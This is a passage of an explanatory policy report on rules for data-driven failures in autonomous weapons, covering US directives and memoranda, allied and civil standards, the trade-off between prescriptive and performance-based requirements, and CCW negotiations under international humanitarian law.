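An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. It needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures later differ substantially from those approved. A move from desert to snowy forest might count as a substantial difference, and so might retraining. But a full review every two weeks is unrealistic, and officials will probably treat most retraining as minor.

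Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. The most important are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. The 2023 version added the defence of uncrewed vehicles. A Patriot battery protecting a base or a cruiser defending itself would probably be exempt, even though such systems were involved in the best-documented shootings of friendly aircraft. The testing rules still apply to exempt weapons, and officials must document why each one is exempt.

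The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause did not allow the legal review to be waived. The current clause omits that exception, but a separate clause still requires legal reviews.

DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was staying quiet about its reviews nine months after the new version took effect, so the public cannot tell whether reviewers have rejected a weapon because of its data.

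KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

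Ten projects are too few to estimate how common the problem is. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But three officials could not say whether monitoring would happen, which is worrying because monitoring is the part of the directive closest to OOD detection.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

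No revised text appears to have become public by early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, covered the department's plans for autonomous weapons on 2 December without mentioning one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or approved a new version without releasing it. The 2023 version remains the latest public version.

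The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might contain. It orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".

Taken literally, that requirement demands more than the 2023 directive does, because nobody can guarantee that a learned recogniser will work well outside the conditions it was trained for. A weapon could still reasonably comply by detecting that it had left its operating envelope and holding fire, if holding fire counts as "a level of performance". One sentence in the updated directive could clarify whether it does. A detector with a working fallback also fits the memorandum's definition of controllability, which is the ability to monitor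 a system and take corrective action.

The White House also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, due by 3 October. White House officials will review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may stay secret. Planners must include an AI test range in their roadmap, if money is available. Since the roadmap is about computing, the range may be digital rather than the physical kind that Cummings recommends.

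Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon a week after the memorandum that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He pointed out that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that an ally would restrict or revoke US access to its bases. This motive for deception differs from those in the earlier sections because the enemy would gain from the wrong attack itself, even with no target of its own to protect.

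Congress could put testing rules into law, which would be harder for the Pentagon to change than its own directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, but that approval does not make them law.

### Targeting doctrine and faster approvals

US joint targeting doctrine sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine anticipates a move from systems where humans initiate actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also raises the possibility that the armed forces will have to adopt "completely autonomous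 systems".

These passages come from a chapter on the future of targeting, so they describe possible developments and do not authorise any weapon. The doctrine warns that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The document is unclassified but not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers degraded sensors or unfamiliar inputs. If operators do move from starting each action to watching the AI start it, they will depend more on alarms to know when to step in.

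The directive may not cover software that only recommends targets, because it does not apply to systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Without such a change, a fusion error in a targeting platform that never went through the directive's tests could arguably lead to a missile strike.

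Approvals for weapons that shoot down drones are getting faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 requiring interim or conditional approvals when tests show low or manageable risk. Each service must use relevant test results from other services, and none may repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

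Reusing test results saves time and makes sense for a radar mount or a fuse. It is riskier for a learned recogniser, because a test in an empty desert reveals little about how the software will behave at a harbour full of gulls and light aircraft. Officials could address this by treating a new environment as a material change. The memo also directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay. This is fair, because drones can kill people at an undefended base while the paperwork is being completed.

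### Britain, NATO and Japan

The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers military AI in general, including weapons, and its first part binds the ministry's own staff. It implements five ethical principles from 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee compliance within the defence organisations.

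JSP 936 is broader than the US directive because it also covers software that only advises people. It works mainly through risk assessment, documentation and assurance. A British project team therefore has to justify its choice of sensors and detectors, but JSP 936 doesn't prescribe a standard set.

NATO's members agreed principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The principles call for each AI application to have explicit, well-defined uses, and for its users to be able to detect unintended consequences and switch it off. The wording closely follows the American ethical principles of 2020, which Directive 3000.09 repeats. A well-defined use is close to an operating envelope, and an out-of-distribution detector is one way to notice that a system has left that envelope. But the principles are political commitments, and each member decides how to apply them. A NATO review board began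 work on a certification standard for responsible AI in 2023, which could eventually give the allies a common test.

Japan's defence ministry published guidelines in June 2025 for AI in the equipment it develops. They sort equipment by risk, based on how much the AI affects the use of destructive force, and require legal and technical review of high-risk equipment. The guidelines again regulate the process and leave the choice of components to the developer.

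### Civil rules for AI, aircraft and cars

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It names technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way developers may achieve this, but does not require it. The article also requires measures against inputs designed to make a model fail.

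The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sold the same recogniser to armies and civilian customers, it would have to meet Article 15 for any high-risk civilian use once that article applies, and the armies might benefit from the same engineering.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to requiring out-of-distribution detection. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA says applicants should design a system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance holds. Checking the distribution matters because a foggy image can have ordinary brightness values and still be unlike the training data. Applicants also have to consider whether they need another layer of protection for the remaining risk, such as a conventional backup system.

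EASA's guidance is not yet binding. It covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, so it does not address the kind of autonomy that defines an autonomous weapon. EASA also does not regulate military aircraft.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the sensors or algorithms are not good enough for the situation. Data-driven failures in autonomous weapons are defined in almost the same way. Manufacturers look for conditions that could trigger such hazards, change the design where necessary, and test for both known and unforeseen dangerous situations. They must set a criterion for acceptable risk and show that the vehicle meets it before release, and they keep monitoring for new hazards afterwards. Possible design changes include using different kinds of sensor, and detecting when a sensor is disturbed and restricting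 what the car may do.

The standard is voluntary unless a contract or an approval authority requires it. An army could adopt its process for a weapon with few changes, but it would have to account for an opponent who is also looking for the situations in which the weapon becomes dangerous.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Redundancy | Sensor fusion | Unfamiliar inputs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
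| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | US Department of Defense | Not named | Not named | Monitoring for changes in data inputs, not necessarily on board | The department's testers, and senior officials unless the weapon is exempt |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | US national security agencies | Not named | Not named | Robustness outside intended conditions | The agencies, with White House review of test methods |
| JSP 936 (2024) | UK Ministry of Defence | General duty of reliability and robustness | Same general duty | Same general duty | Responsible AI Senior Officers |
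| NATO principles (2021) | Member states, politically | Not named | Not named | Ability to detect unintended consequences | Each member state |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk civilian AI | One permitted way to achieve robustness | Not named | Resilience to errors and hostile inputs | Often the developer, sometimes an outside body, with supervision by national authorities |
| EASA guidance (2024) | Nobody strictly; guides applicants for civil approval | Extra protection where risk remains | No separate duty | Monitoring of input range and distribution | EASA |
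| ISO 21448 (2022) | Car makers that adopt it | One possible remedy | One possible remedy | Search for unknown dangerous situations | The manufacturer, plus assessors where a contract or authority requires them |

### Should a rule require a component or a result?

A prescriptive rule requires a component, such as a second sensor. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum rate of wrong attacks, and lets the developer decide how to reach it.

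An inspector can check for a second sensor in minutes, but its presence does not show that it helps. Some of the fused detectors described earlier did worse after losing a sensor than versions built for only one. A fixed list of required parts can also keep an old design in use after a better one is available. On a small drone, the required parts may reduce flight time that would have been better used to look at the target again.

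A performance rule avoids these problems if testers can measure the result. Rare failures make this hard. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 failure-free trials. Testers also cannot measure performance against disguises that an enemy has not yet invented.

Civil aviation combines the two. Under EASA's rules for large aeroplanes, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. The rules also say that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Nobody can test the first requirement directly, because the test would need about three billion flight hours, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. Engineers have to rely on analysis instead, and the ban on single points of failure gives some protection if the analysis is wrong. Even this combination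 has limits, as the two frozen vanes on the Lufthansa A321 showed.

For weapons, it makes sense to set performance levels for failures common enough to measure, and to require components for failures that are rare or that an enemy is likely to cause. A rule against attacking when the data link fails, for example, imposes little burden and does not require an estimate of how often jamming occurs.

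### Two sample requirements and their loopholes

A prescriptive requirement might read: "The weapon shall carry sensors of at least two modalities and an OOD detector, and shall not begin an attack while the detector's alarm is active."

A developer could comply by using a fusion network that has learned to depend almost entirely on one of its two sensors, as BEVFusion depended on lidar. One dust cloud could still blind both sensors. The words "begin an attack" do not cover a missile that is already diving when the alarm starts.

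The worst loophole is the detector's threshold, because a developer can set it to give fewer false alarms and the weapon still complies, even though the detector misses far more. If the scores follow bell curves, lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.01% can cut the catch rate from 80% to about 11%.

The buyer could close this loophole by requiring the detector to flag at least 80% of a secret set of civilian vehicles at the threshold used in service. The prescriptive rule would then include a performance level.

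A performance-based requirement might read: "The weapon shall attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it examines, shown with 95% confidence."

A weapon that never attacks anything would pass, so the rule must also require it to attack a minimum share of real targets. A developer could also make the test easier to pass by choosing easy conditions, counting each video frame as a separate vehicle, or repeating the test and reporting only the best result. A weapon with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, but its chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts is 40%.

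A tighter version could read, "In each combination of light and weather in the operating envelope, the weapon, running the delivered software version, shall attack none of 3,000 civilian vehicles in independent trials. An independent tester shall choose vehicles that the developer has not used. The weapon shall also attack at least 80% of real targets. The developer may repeat the test only after correcting a documented fault."

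This is much harder to evade, but it is expensive. Testing four combinations of light and weather would take 12,000 passes, or 1,000 flying hours at five minutes per pass. A buyer who can afford only 100 hours could run 300 passes in each combination and would have to accept a limit of 1 in 100. Retests also weaken the result, so if one were allowed, each test would need about 3,700 trials to keep the overall confidence at 95%.

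Even the tighter version covers only the listed conditions. For anything else, the buyer still needs the weapon to detect that it has left its operating envelope and stop, which means requiring a component after all.

### Contracts, certificates and release conditions

A procurement contract can require either a specific design or a level of performance. The buyer can specify two sensor types in the parts list, or hold back part of the price until the weapon passes a performance test. The contract can also require the supplier to provide what testers will need later, such as detailed logs, a description of the training data and an interface for injecting faults.

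NSPM-11 requires agencies to use contracts or other means to prevent companies from disabling, degrading or materially changing AI systems without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement should stop a supplier from lowering a detector's sensitivity in an update without approval, though it could also slow an urgent correction. A careful contract would state that a weapon automatically holding fire does not count as the company disabling it.

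Suppliers may have less room to set their own conditions. According to the Arms Control Association, a Pentagon policy requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The association also reports that the department took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. A use can be lawful even if no one has tested the model under the conditions involved. A supplier that is not allowed to forbid such a use could at least state in the contract that its performance figures do not cover it.

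Different people may soon be writing US contracts for these weapons. Hegseth created Project Agincourt in September 2026 to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the Pentagon office leading the project can already influence testing priorities and will prototype a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Vincent reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by October 2027. Standard contract clauses agreed before then could apply to many drone programmes at once, whereas adding them later would mean reopening each contract.

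Certification gives the decision to an authority that neither builds nor buys the weapon. A certificate could list required components, performance results or both, for one software version and one operating envelope. Such a certificate works well when a design stays the same for years but badly when engineers retrain a drone's recogniser every two weeks. The authority could instead approve a retraining procedure in advance, with fixed tests that each version must pass, and spend its time on unusual changes and surprise inspections.

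Release conditions let a force start using a weapon in a narrow range of conditions and widen that range as evidence accumulates. For example, a force could permit a drone to operate for 90 days in open countryside in daylight, and in villages only after enough successful trials there. The permission would lapse if the drone attacked a civilian vehicle or if its alarm rate rose above a set level. The counter-drone memo already provides for conditional and time-limited approvals, so the United States would not need a new kind of approval.

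Temporary approvals tend to become permanent when a weapon is useful and its users are busy. An approval should therefore expire unless a named official renews it after reviewing the test results, the alarm record and any incidents.

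## Could international law require them?

International law could require these safeguards, because treaties already require safety features on other weapons. For example, a Hague convention of 1907 forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. No treaty yet mentions redundant sensors, sensor fusion or out-of-distribution detection, but existing law may require an armed force to use a safeguard it already has. In November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument that could require more.

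### Duties during an attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists its main duties as distinguishing between civilians and combatants, avoiding disproportionate civilian harm and taking feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) contains much of the detail. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined it, though customary law binds them to the same basic principles.

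Under Article 57 of the protocol, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that destroying it would cause excessive civilian harm.

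The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to meet with an autonomous weapon, because there may be nobody watching the target after launch. A machine has no legal duties, so the people who launch it must arrange beforehand for it to stop. One way is to use an OOD detector with a working fallback. But an alarm from the detector does not make it "apparent" that a vehicle is civilian, since a tank covered in branches could also trigger it. The alarm is more relevant to the duty to verify, because it warns that the recogniser's label may be worthless as verification.

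### Is an available safeguard a feasible precaution?

Later treaties define feasible precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. Whether a safeguard is feasible under this definition depends largely on whether the force already has it.

If the weapon has a detector, turning it on takes almost no effort. A commander who left it off near a village would therefore need a good military reason, such as an enemy exploiting its alarms.

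Suppose a force has 40 drones with a second sensor and an out-of-distribution detector, and 160 without. A plain drone mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target, and the safeguards stop 80% of those mistakes. If the drones examine 500 civilian vehicles during an attack beside a town, the chance of attacking at least one by mistake is 39% with plain drones and 10% with the better-equipped ones. A commander who knew this and had enough of the better drones available would find it hard to justify sending the plain ones.

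The argument is much weaker if the force never bought the safeguard. The people planning an attack can only choose among the weapons they have, and states have not generally accepted that Article 57 obliges them to buy precision-guided bombs. A state that refuses a cheap and effective safeguard has arguably made the precaution impossible by its own choice, which is a fair moral point but a strained reading of Article 57.

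Some delegations have linked data quality to the duty to take precautions. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks in Geneva, Ukraine's delegate treats reducing bias as one of the precautions an attacker must take. Utrecht University's delegate argues that the duty depends on predictability, because nobody can take precautions against effects they cannot foresee.

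### What can a weapons review add?

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This weapons review applies when a state is buying a weapon, a stage that Article 57 mostly does not cover.

Reviewers will rarely reject a weapon for lacking a detector. The law prohibits weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects cannot be limited. A drone that wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as targets probably doesn't fall under that ban, and no treaty sets a permitted error rate. But reviewers can attach conditions. They might find a drone lawful only in open country, in daylight and with its detector set to the threshold used in testing, which would make the detector compulsory for that drone.

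Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. Ukraine's delegate pointed out that some parties to the protocol have no review procedure, while some states outside it have effective ones.

It is also unclear whether a retrained recogniser counts as a new weapon. Britain proposed a review whenever a change has a "material impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects. A less sensitive alarm threshold would probably trigger such a review. The experts did not settle the point. At a later preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed reviews of modified systems among the matters missing from the agreed text, and the United States said the group ran out of time to agree on them.

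### The responsibility paradox

UNIDIR's *Known Unknowns* describes a problem with assigning blame when autonomous weapons fail. Some failures are certain to happen, but a specific failure may be unforeseeable. If a drone destroys a harvester by mistake, its commander could truthfully say that some such mistake was bound to happen and that nobody could have predicted this one.

Criminal law mostly deals with individual attacks. Attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker meant to do it, and a commander who sincerely expected the drone to hit a tank did not mean to attack civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough, but ordinary carelessness usually isn't. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but that rule doesn't cover drones because a drone cannot commit a crime.

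A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if no individual is guilty. But it may still argue that a reasonable mistake broke no rule, in which case the paradox arises again.

Product liability offers a way around this problem. A carmaker may know that some brakes will fail without knowing which, and a court can ask whether the company took reasonable care over the whole fleet. The equivalent question for a weapon is whether its owners tested it properly, monitored it and withdrew it after incidents. This seems a much better question than whether anyone foresaw the harvester, but it will be hard to get anybody to answer it, because the victims will often live in enemy territory and have no court to go to.

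### Does an ignored alarm change who is answerable?

An operator may know that the system can make mistakes in general, but an alarm warns of a possible mistake about a particular object. An operator who then approves the attack without checking further cannot claim to have had no warning. But overriding an alarm does not prove carelessness, since most alarms may be false. An investigator would need to know how much time the operator had, what else they checked and what they had been told about the detector's reliability.

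If somebody disabled the detector, scrutiny shifts to that person and whoever allowed it. If the weapon raised an alarm that no human received and then attacked anyway, scrutiny shifts to the people who chose "continue" as the fallback and those who approved that choice.

This creates a bad incentive, because a force that doesn't install detectors will never have to explain why it ignored an alarm. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), from a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, partly addresses this by calling for states and individuals to remain accountable for "both actions and omissions" throughout a system's life. Leaving out an affordable safeguard could count as an omission, although the document creates no legal penalty.

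Utrecht University's delegate suggested that states keep operational logs good enough to reconstruct how a weapon functioned. Without them, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an alarm was ignored or never sounded.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts drafted "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without a decision on whether it would be binding. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirms that the group reached consensus on the night of 4 September.

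According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for identification, selection and engagement functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. It also prohibited using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

The adopted version omits much of this wording. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or to design and development. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. France's list of gaps also includes the technical characteristics of tests.

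The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the remaining elements require human judgement and control, and include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. Those measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. A government could cite this requirement to support testing a recogniser in fog as well as sunshine, but it falls far short of a duty to fit a detector. According to a post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the report does little more than restate existing humanitarian law.

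The deleted words were weaker than their supporters sometimes suggest. Britain's delegate observed that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. "Reliable" is nearly as vague without an error rate or test conditions. The dispute over testing mattered more. Utrecht University's delegate objected to dropping the word "variable", because a weapon could then pass after tests in a narrow range of places. The proposed replacement, "representative and anticipated" environments, would be an improvement, but it leaves out the unanticipated conditions that OOD detection is meant to catch.

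The definition may also leave a gap. Shortly before the report's adoption, in den Bosch said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its makers intended. It includes a weapon that chooses for itself among a class of targets, such as any tank in an area. The text treats a specific group of targets differently if personnel have picked it out themselves, such as one particular formation. A drone sent against such a formation might therefore fall outside the definition, even though its software could confuse a tank in the formation with a tractor parked nearby.

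### The mandate of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Anews reports that it gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the way to a binding instrument was "still open".

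The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Under such a treaty, a detector could help to show that a weapon is predictable enough to be legal, but the evidence would have to come from tests of the whole weapon. The ICRC also wants to confine these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, which would exclude objects that are military targets only because of how they are used. Its example is a bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying civilians. No recogniser can detect that change from a picture of the bus, so this restriction might prevent more data-driven failures than an extra sensor would.

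Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that existing law fully applies, that these weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the November talks to obstruct stricter limits.

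The United States also opposed binding rules. Its delegates want the group to clarify how existing humanitarian law applies and which measures would help states comply with it. This position is more reasonable than critics allow, since the law already forbids attacks on civilians and a new treaty could repeat that ban without making any recogniser more accurate. But the United States also helped remove the words on reliability, which were among the few that addressed how the weapons work.

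Many states support negotiations, but counts vary. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. LB.ua reports that more than 100 states favoured a treaty in November. The ICRC says 163 states backed a UN resolution in October that called for negotiating an instrument, though they did not necessarily support a binding one. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single state can block agreement despite this support.

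Some researchers want the rules to follow the technology more closely. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) focuses on weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, and lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among their new risks. Treating these weapons separately has a clear advantage, because retraining and OOD detection matter a great deal for a learned recogniser but hardly at all for a ship's gun that follows a written rule. The rules would need to define AI carefully, or developers could avoid them by describing their software as something else.

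### The 2023 Political Declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, has the wording closest to the three safeguards, but it is not legally binding. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though Russia and China had not.

States that endorse the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy agree that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and be rigorously tested for those uses throughout its life. Defence personnel should be able to audit its data sources. States should also build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

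That comes close to describing an OOD detector with a fallback, although a government could also comply by giving an operator an off switch. In a data-driven failure, the operator may use the switch too late. A drone diving at a tractor behaves as it would when diving at a tank, so an observer may notice nothing unusual until it hits.

### Would technical duties legitimise weapons that should be banned?

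The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. From that point of view, a rule on sensor quality could make a weapon that should be banned seem legitimate. A government might argue that its drone is acceptable because it has two sensors and a certified detector.

There is some historical support for this worry. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than 4 kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Germany's SMArt 155 shell, which searches for armoured vehicles without an operator's approval, remains lawful under this exemption.

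A 1996 CCW protocol requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If exactly 10% survive the first stage, the backup must disable 99 of every 100 that remain. The protocol thus requires redundancy and sets a measurable limit on failures, under the same convention states are now using to discuss autonomous weapons. By the rule of three, a test of about 3,000 mines with no failures would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the mines meet the 1-in-1,000 limit.

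The mine protocol did not prevent a ban on anti-personnel mines, which many states agreed to a year later. But the United States did not join the ban, and its later policies defended mines that switch themselves off. Technical rules can evidently coexist with a ban, but states that reject the ban can cite those rules to justify their position.

A treaty could keep prohibitions separate from technical duties by stating that meeting a technical duty never makes a prohibited weapon lawful. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a similar two-tier approach, with bans on some autonomous weapons and limits on all the others. The separation matters most for weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. A second sensor would do little to reduce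 that risk.

### Can rivals check each other's software?

A rule requiring out-of-distribution detectors would be harder to verify than a limit on missile numbers or gun size. A drone with a working detector can look identical to one whose detector threshold has been set so that it never raises an alarm. An army could also load different software after passing an inspection.

States will not readily share their code either. Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report requires sharing source code or training data. Armies have a security reason to withhold code, because an enemy who had it could search for disguises that fool the weapon.

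Inspectors could partly check compliance without reading a drone's software. They could record the software's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it on a later visit. This would reveal changes in the drones they inspected but not in drones kept elsewhere. A second sensor is easier to verify because it is visible, so negotiators might be tempted to require sensors and ignore how the software uses them.

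Humanitarian law mostly works without inspectors. For example, nobody verifies in peacetime that a rival's pilots will spare hospitals. States rely on training, discipline, reciprocity and investigation after the event, and a duty to fit safeguards could rely on them too. Compliance would be imperfect, but even a state that distrusts its rivals benefits from a detector that stops its weapons from hitting its own troops.

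Voluntary information exchange between states is the most promising place to start. The United States proposed that states share how they carry out their legal obligations for these weapons, Britain saw value in exchanging practice on weapons reviews, and India wanted the group to compare how states apply the agreed elements. States could describe how many independent trials they run and how they keep test objects out of training data, without revealing thresholds or results.

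Rival states could even share images of their own ambulances and tractors, taken from several angles and in infrared, because each has an interest in the other's weapons recognising them. The recipient would have to check for cheating, since a government might include a few missile launchers labelled as farm machinery. Voluntary exchange also tends to attract states that already test carefully, so it would reveal least about those that don't.

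### More sensors, more personal data

A drone that observes for longer and with more sensors is more likely to detect a driver or a child beside a truck, but it also records people's faces, number plates and movements. To train a recognition system on local civilian traffic, an army may have to film a district for weeks. The incident records that investigators need will also contain images of the dead and of bystanders.

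The data could also remain in use after the war. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons that target people may later be used in policing, where human rights law sets much stricter limits on force. A government could then identify civilians using footage that was gathered to protect them from misidentification.

Most of this risk comes from keeping the data. A drone that checks ten images a second for 12 minutes takes 7,200 pictures, but it could compare them on board and save only the few that preceded an alarm or an attack. Adding infrared or radar usually reveals less about a person's identity than adding a sharper camera. Developers can blur faces in shared test sets, provided they check that the blur does not cause the detector to flag images as unfamiliar.

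Stricter deletion makes investigations harder, though, because the image that would explain a wrongful attack may be one that nobody thought worth saving. A workable rule might be to seal the full recording for a fixed period, let only investigators open it, and delete it if no one has reported an incident by then. The period would have to be long, because families in a war zone may need months to reach anyone who will take a complaint.
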